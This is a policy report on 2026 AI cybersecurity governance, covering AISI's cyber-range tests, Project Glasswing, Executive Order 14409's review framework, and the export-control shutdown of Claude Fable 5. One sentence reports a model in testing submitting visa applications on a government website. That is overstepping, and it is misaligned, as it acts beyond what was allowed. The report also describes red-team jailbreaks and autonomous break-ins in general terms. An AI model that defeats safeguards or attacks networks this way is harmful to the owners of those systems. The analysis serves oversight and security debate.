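In October, Anthropic began offering free scans by its strongest models to open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck. The new service leaves more of that checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports, confirmed six, all minor, and still had nine to assess.

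### What later models did without safeguards

The British institute's April test did not establish whether a model could defeat a better-defended network. The institute spent five months building such a network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier simulations, it has no weak route in for the model to find.

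AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

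Each model started with a computer that could reach the network but no passwords for it. Its only instruction was to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. The models worked out theories about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains:

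- The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to respond to an intrusion.
- One set of Windows security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of the break-in.
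- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services.

The router mistake does not fully explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. The lack of a security team is a more serious limitation, because a median run lasted most of a day, which would have given human defenders time to notice something. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

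Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five working attacks that an unreleased model put together against real software. One took over Linux machines without the victim clicking on anything, and others began with a single click in the Chrome or Safari browser.

Together these results make a strong case against releasing such a model with no safeguards, even on servers the developer controls. The developer could close an attacker's account, but perhaps only after a break-in that took five hours and cost $50. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, which some sceptics cite because no catastrophe followed, is weak evidence about unrestricted release. GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits, and OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models only to vetted users.

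The results are much weaker evidence against a release with good safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker can keep trying until one of the remaining 8.5% gets through, so the company also has to watch accounts for repeated attempts. Still, an attacker facing those obstacles has much less to work with than the models had in the British institute's test.

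The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it, and published the results on 1 December, when the model was already on sale. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its own scale, but released it with safeguards. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which could only sometimes defeat a much weaker network.

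### Who got the model and who did not

Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview to protect themselves. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. A rival that was left out had no public authority to appeal to. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be better suited to such work in the medium term.

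In Anthropic's defence, someone had to choose the partners quickly, and their software reaches billions of people. A repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, not only the partners. CAISI, with a budget of $10 million a year, may not have been able to draw up a better list.

That defence works less well for organisations with weaknesses specific to their own systems. An update from Microsoft cannot fix a hospital's badly configured network or a program that a foreign ministry wrote for itself. All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly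 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of those. Glasswing's members have since moved into a wider programme for vetted security professionals.

Programmers and researchers who would have used Mythos Preview for work unrelated to security also had to use weaker models for nine weeks. Nobody seems to have measured what they lost. The loss was limited to the difference between Mythos Preview and the next-best model, and the high price would have put off some users anyway.

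Restriction also gives defenders only a temporary head start, as Anthropic admitted. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and it warned that some might release them without safeguards. Releasing the weights of such a model openly would end the head start completely. Epoch AI's index suggests that OpenAI was about four months behind in April, if progress continued at its usual pace. A few months helps a company like Mozilla, which can repair its software in that time, much more than it helps a volunteer with hundreds of unread reports.

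### The leak and the shortage of computing power

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that, despite the restriction, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported this account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

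No harm came to light, and Anthropic could cut off access because the model ran on servers. But if hobbyists could get in, a foreign intelligence service might have too, and been harder to detect. The leak also weakens the case for simply admitting more organisations, since each new member and supplier is another possible way in. Anthropic required new members to meet its security standards before they got access.

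Some critics doubted that safety was the real reason for the restriction. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review partly supports him on finding flaws, but not on exploiting them.

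Others suspected that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve the public. The Information reported that, according to the leaked draft, Mythos was very expensive to run and the company would have to make it much more efficient before any general release. Anthropic was already struggling to keep up with demand for its service. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company still maintained its motive was purely safety.

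Anthropic may have had both motives. The draft is good evidence that cost would have delayed a general release anyway, but it does not show that Anthropic made up the danger, which the British institute's tests confirmed. The motive matters little to whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model in April. It matters more for predicting what companies will do next, because a company that withholds a model partly because it lacks servers has less reason to do so once it has bought more.

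## Executive Order 14409: voluntary review under unpublished rules

Anthropic alone decided to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, and it chose who could use the model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the federal government take part in both kinds of decision if the developer agrees. The order's review process covers only hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention biological or chemical weapons, so testing for those dangers still depends on CAISI's separate agreements with developers.

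### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 gave three parts of the government 60 days to design a review process. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the military's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The process works like this:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting CISA, the White House and the military.
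2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If the model does qualify, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

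Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits section 3 but not the government's other powers, including the export controls it used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought officials had treated it unfairly could not sue under the order.

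There is no instruction for what should happen if the tests go badly. Officials could ask the developer to delay the launch or strengthen its safeguards, but on paper the testing is voluntary and the developer could refuse.

The order's design is more like Project Glasswing than drug approval. It gives defenders a head start and lets the government help choose them, which partly answers the complaint that a private company was deciding who could protect themselves. A small hospital has a better chance of being heard by a federal agency than by Anthropic, provided the agency knows about the hospital and has a model to offer it.

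### From 90 days to 30

In May the White House had been considering a stronger order. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a possible order requiring developers to get approval before deploying a model. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* cites reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days for review. The website Tech Jacks Solutions says that this review was mandatory and that the White House pulled the draft on 21 May. Twelve days later, Trump signed the version with a shorter, voluntary review.

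But sources disagree about what the 30 days are counted from. The order counts them back from release to the trusted partners, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describe it that way. Many others count back from public release, including *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, and the news site California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. The White House may have caused the confusion. Its fact sheet described up to 30 days of early access for the government and the trusted partners together before public release, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

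If the 30 days end at public release, the public waits at most 30 days. If they end when the partners get the model, the public must also wait while the partners use it, and the order sets no limit on that stage. If that stage lasted 63 days, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5, the whole wait could reach 93 days, about as long as the review in the abandoned draft. In the earlier invented example, where a day's access is worth $50 million to users, the cost would rise from $1.5 billion to about $4.7 billion. Review would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a dangerous model were above about 9%, rather than 3%, although repairs by the partners would make up for some of the loss.

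Only a small group can read the final framework, so outsiders can't use it to settle the matter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) refers to a 30-day "pre-release" review and says officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That fits the shorter wait somewhat better, but it is weak evidence of what the framework says, since the framework may use the order's wording.

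### What is known of the August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that this group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms. Forlini also found it unclear whether the text was final.

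People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. This vagueness makes launches harder to plan and lets officials treat similar models differently, though it does not expose anyone to a penalty, because a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered.

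The reported handling rules keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that the developer's own staff would have to use the model less. If so, the rules would also reduce the danger from models used only inside the company, which many review proposals don't cover. An unreleased OpenAI model played a part in a recent break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

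Asking for models that are nearly ready to launch lets testers examine something close to what the public will use, so their results are less likely to be out of date by launch day. But fewer of the 30 days then overlap with the developer's own tests, so an early look followed by a short final check would delay users' access less.

### Why open-weight models are exempt

The framework does not cover open-weight models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Yicai reports that officials told the companies they would not test such models under the framework for now.

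This leaves out open models, for which advance testing matters most because nobody can recall them after release. But a voluntary American scheme could never have covered the strongest open models, because most are Chinese and Chinese developers have little reason to want the American government's approval. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who said the scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

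Some American developers of open models, however, might have volunteered. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on such models, saying that open models increase competition and help defenders. The exemption spares these companies a delay, but Nolan found that some were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. They worried that customers would prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that Chinese open-source companies could also benefit.

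### Still secret in the autumn

On 8 September, news broke that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

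At the end of September, the administration added another arrangement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The four-point plan is built on independent audits and stronger internal controls, and it is also not legally binding. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), officials and company leaders set deadlines for its four main goals on 3 December, and the companies are supposed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

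In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies had to report and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. But the task force named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

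### The case for a quick, voluntary and partly secret scheme

There are sound reasons to give the NSA a role and to keep the tests classified. The NSA may know which flaws foreign spies are using, or which government systems would fail against a particular attack. A private tester cannot design a benchmark around these secrets, and publishing such a benchmark would help attackers. A public threshold would also let a developer train a model to score just below it.

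A voluntary scheme can also start sooner than a compulsory one. Ball and Frazier had found that existing law gave the president no clear power to compel testing, and Congress would have needed time to pass a new law. The order produced a framework in 60 days. If the framework works badly, officials can change it without waiting for Congress, which is useful when neither side knows which tests will matter in a year. George Ng of the software company GGWP similarly told TechTarget that the voluntary approach gives both sides time to work out what the government should review.

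Victoria Espinel, head of the industry group Business Software Alliance, welcomed the order's phased approach. Tyler Saltsman, chief executive of the AI company EdgeRunner AI, thought many business customers would accept a short review if it improved security. Ng expected little effect on everyday work such as reviewing documents, which existing models already do well, but a larger effect on cybersecurity and defence. These are predictions businesspeople made in June rather than measurements of the effects of delay.

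The Congressional Research Service says the review might catch problems earlier, but could fail if developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. Government systems holding details of unreleased models would also be an attractive target for spies.

### Licensing in all but name

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies cannot really refuse the review. Conner relies mostly on what happened in the weeks after Trump signed the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a wider release.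 Conner thinks OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that every later developer will too.

People with very different politics have reached similar conclusions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private that could be more burdensome than Biden's rules. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the scheme amounts to "soft compliance", because a company has no room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

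Customers can add to the pressure, even if the administration threatens no one. Saltsman and Trevor Horwitz, of the security firm TrustNet, expected buyers to start requiring participation, especially in government and heavily regulated industries.

The argument is strong, but the events of June do not prove all of it. The framework did not exist when the government acted against Anthropic, so Anthropic was not being punished for refusing to follow it. The Center also concedes that the action may have been legitimate. The action did show that the government was willing to take a model off the market at short notice, and a company planning a launch would be foolish to ignore that. Abolishing the framework would not remove the threat, because the government's power to do this comes from export-control law. Congress would have to limit that power.

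A formal licence would in some ways be better for developers. A drug company knows what evidence it must submit and how long the FDA has to respond. A developer that agrees to an informal request to wait has no published standard to meet, no deadline it can enforce and no refusal to challenge in court. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, therefore argues for the kind of formal review body that the order rules out, and warns that unpredictable pauses in access to American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

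### Who gains from unpublished rules

Companies that have seen the framework can prepare for it because they know roughly when to submit a model, what security they need and which officials to call, while their competitors have to guess. According to Stan, Semafor found that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

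Large developers also have an advantage because of their size. Horwitz pointed out that they have more staff and more mature security, and can better absorb a delay. A start-up with one product might not survive a month's delay in launching it. Grabowski and Vernon's findings on drug regulation raise the same concern.

However, the incumbents also bear most of the delays, because they build most of the models that the framework covers. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it, and a smaller rival could use those 30 days to catch up. The incumbents' larger advantage probably comes from being able to influence the rules, and from any commercial value in having passed a federal review.

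Because the rules are secret, outsiders also cannot check whether the scheme works. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, said the rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it.

The White House replied that it was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Officials may lawfully keep an unclassified framework private, but that is not a reason to do so. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing when the 30 days begin, how a company can object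 to a result, or who approves the partners. The White House could publish these rules while keeping the tests secret.

### Room for political favours

The Center for American Progress also worries that a president could abuse this much discretion. It imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. A president could hold back one company's model and let through a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. The article cites an executive order against "woke AI" and the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic, which began in February.

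These are only possibilities, but people outside the process might not find out if they happened. If the government had to publish its list of trusted partners and its reasons for each delay, favouritism would be much easier to spot. An agency with more distance from the president would also help, but CAISI has been moving closer to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that some CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

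Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills to put review into law, told Nolan that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency", where people can see and question it. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and to question its basis for restricting Anthropic. In response to the wider charge, the administration mainly points to the order's text, which says participation is voluntary and rules out licensing. The text describes the law fairly, but it does not address how officials behave when they make a request.

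### Whether the government can do the testing

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so it can clearly run tests, but its budget is a more serious problem. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operational budget at $15 million and considers that too little for its tasks. FedScoop reports a budget of $10 million for fiscal 2026, unchanged from the previous two years. IFP may be counting money from other sources, but the difference is small compared with estimates of what CAISI needs.

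| Proposal | Annual budget for CAISI |
|---|---|
| Bill approved by the House science committee | $20 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill | About $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives the highest figures, for an enlarged centre with its own high-security computers. The expense would be large for a small agency but much smaller than the possible harm. If delays cost $50 million a day, as in the invented example, an extra $100 million a year would pay for itself by shortening reviews by two days.

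Good tests also become less useful as models improve. This happened to the British institute's Zero Energy network once OpenAI's newest models could defeat it. A classified benchmark will have the same problem unless someone keeps making it harder. The order provides no new money for that, so agencies have to rely on their existing budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The government as a whole can do more than CAISI's budget suggests. The order gives the central role to the NSA and mentions NIST, CAISI's parent, only as one of the bodies to consult. CAISI also leads a testing group that draws on the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. But according to Yicai, the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary share the lead on the framework. A developer that gets conflicting answers from them may not know which to follow.

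### The request about British testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them, according to a Politico report summarized by Reuters and carried in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes another explanation, "Because they're American companies".

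The companies apparently did not object. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1 after the request. But Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, so the White House may not have been the only reason.

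Testing at home first has some merit, since each additional organisation with access is another possible source of leaks. But making UK AISI wait either lengthens the delay before launch or removes a second, better-funded group of testers from the process. The request also supports the argument about de facto licensing, since Anthropic seems to have changed its plans without any public order requiring it to.

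On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and would let American developers give the institute early access again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A month later, UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

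## Claude Fable 5: nineteen days offline under export controls

Ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that kept review voluntary, his administration used export-control law to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

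### Three days on sale

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. They also got it to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

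| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
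| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when Fable 5 went offline, using a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The model responded at 9.57 p.m. and was unavailable at 9.59.

The letter of 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter covered only Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies among the recipients. On 27 June, Axios reported that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree.

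Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, which also blocked more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and had good reason to end the dispute.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

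The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models, including those who worked for Anthropic. Only American citizens and lawful permanent residents could have kept using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Passport checks would not have solved the problem quickly, because many people reach a model through another company's software. As the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a sales platform or coding tool may pass requests to the model automatically. An American company could then break the rule whenever a foreign employee or contractor used the tool, perhaps without either of them knowing which model the tool used. Anthropic already prohibited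 use from within China, but a hosted service can restrict users by location much more easily than by nationality.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the administration's side on social media. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials told Politico that they turned to export controls only after spending hours asking for cooperation.

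Officials had some reason to be nervous about Mythos, the underlying model. On 11 June, the day of Jassy's call, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that he was describing an internal test. The journalist who made the remark famous later warned against taking it literally. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported another motive for the limits, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to Nolan, Semafor, which published the report, said it was unclear what evidence the government had for this. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

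Anthropic published its account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the evening of the shutdown. According to the statement, the directive gave no details of the threat, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than the model's hacking ability in general, and said the flaws it revealed were minor and already known.

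The company later tested that claim on weaker models. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the abilities in the report were by all accounts not cutting-edge.

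Government testers' findings may be compatible, although they seem to differ. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* says that the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's work and that the NSA concluded users could strip the safeguards away. The NSA would have had less than a day for the check. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a weakness, and Anthropic had said at launch that Fable 5's probably did. Officials needed to know how much of the model's hacking ability a user could reach by exploiting it.

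Anthropic has the better evidence on Amazon's demonstration. If Haiku 4.5 can produce the same code, withdrawing Fable 5 does not stop anyone from getting it. The administration could reply that the demonstration was only a warning. The model behind the safeguards was far better at hacking than Haiku 4.5, so a small gap in the safeguards might have led to a larger one, and nobody could rule that out on a Friday afternoon. This would justify a pause while people investigated, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the model offline until July.

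Both sides agree that Amodei did not withdraw the model when officials asked. He argued that the problem was minor, while a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's handling of it showed a "lack of seriousness". Within about two and a half weeks, the company produced a fix that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It might have avoided the order if it had offered that Friday to start working on a fix.

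Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Sacks denied any connection. S&P Global reports that the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Congress the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that he pointed to CAISI when members asked who had done it. Publishing that evaluation would be the simplest way to answer the suspicion.

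### A model that governments had already tested

Fable 5 had been through more pre-release review than almost any earlier model. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards before launch. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that UK AISI partly succeeded, finding a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and one that worked on longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and it released the model.

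The review found weaknesses, as intended, but nobody had settled beforehand how serious a weakness would have to be to stop or reverse the launch. An FDA review, by contrast, ends when a named official approves or rejects the drug. After the testing of Fable 5, the government raised no objection, but three days later other officials treated a similar kind of finding as an emergency.

Compulsory testing would not have fixed this by itself, since the government could already have tested the model. A licensing requirement might have helped, because it would have required someone to decide on the record that the known weaknesses were acceptable. Even then, outsiders would have kept finding new weaknesses. Review before release is therefore a poor guarantee, and officials also need an orderly way to withdraw a hosted model.

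It is also unclear whether Amazon was acting independently of the government. Politico's source said the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. If that is right, part of the government's review continued after the model's release, and users would not have lost access if the same work had been done a week earlier.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

An export control bars certain goods, software or technical information from going abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls for products with both civilian and military uses. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as sending it to that person's home country.

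The bureau can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular transaction by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly often to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Anthropic's letter instead covered every foreigner in the world.

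Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation requires a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the worry about Chinese hackers, but it does not explain why the ban also covered Canadian civilians.

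The bigger legal difficulty is that users of Fable 5 never receive the model. They send requests to Anthropic's servers, and the weights stay there. Earlier controls on AI covered chips and, briefly on paper, model weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

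Commerce could argue that access to a model gradually gives away the technology, because a foreign company can train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead treat a dangerous answer, such as working attack code, as controlled technology itself. However, the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

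Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but the Harvard essay calls treating a chat as a release of technology "a considerable stretch". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling. Until a court or Congress settles the question, any company that offers AI over the internet has to plan for a similar letter. Mayer Brown thinks security tools that look for software flaws are especially exposed.

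The order also worked against other government aims. Rozenshtein notes that a control on foreign nationals could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the model. At the time, the administration was running a programme to sell allies packages of American chips and models. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned of "downstream consequences" from enforcing technology policy this way.

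### The open letter and its critics

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published a letter asking the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former chief security officers and 21 chief executives. The total later reached nearly 150.

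The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. They said the jailbreak allowed only secure code review, which people need to repair software, and that attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, older Claude models or Kimi. Stamos told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept" for a flaw, but only the restricted Mythos models could turn one into a fully automated attack. He added that Chinese hackers were stockpiling flaws while American defenders lost their best tool for fixing them.

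Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, replied that the letter's statements "contradict each other". He argued that if older models are nearly as good as Fable 5, defenders can use them too and have lost little. He also observed that Project Glasswing already kept the strongest hacking abilities away from most defenders. Another critic, the security veteran Davi Ottenheimer, opposed the government's order but accused some signatories of playing down an offensive threat they had previously talked up.

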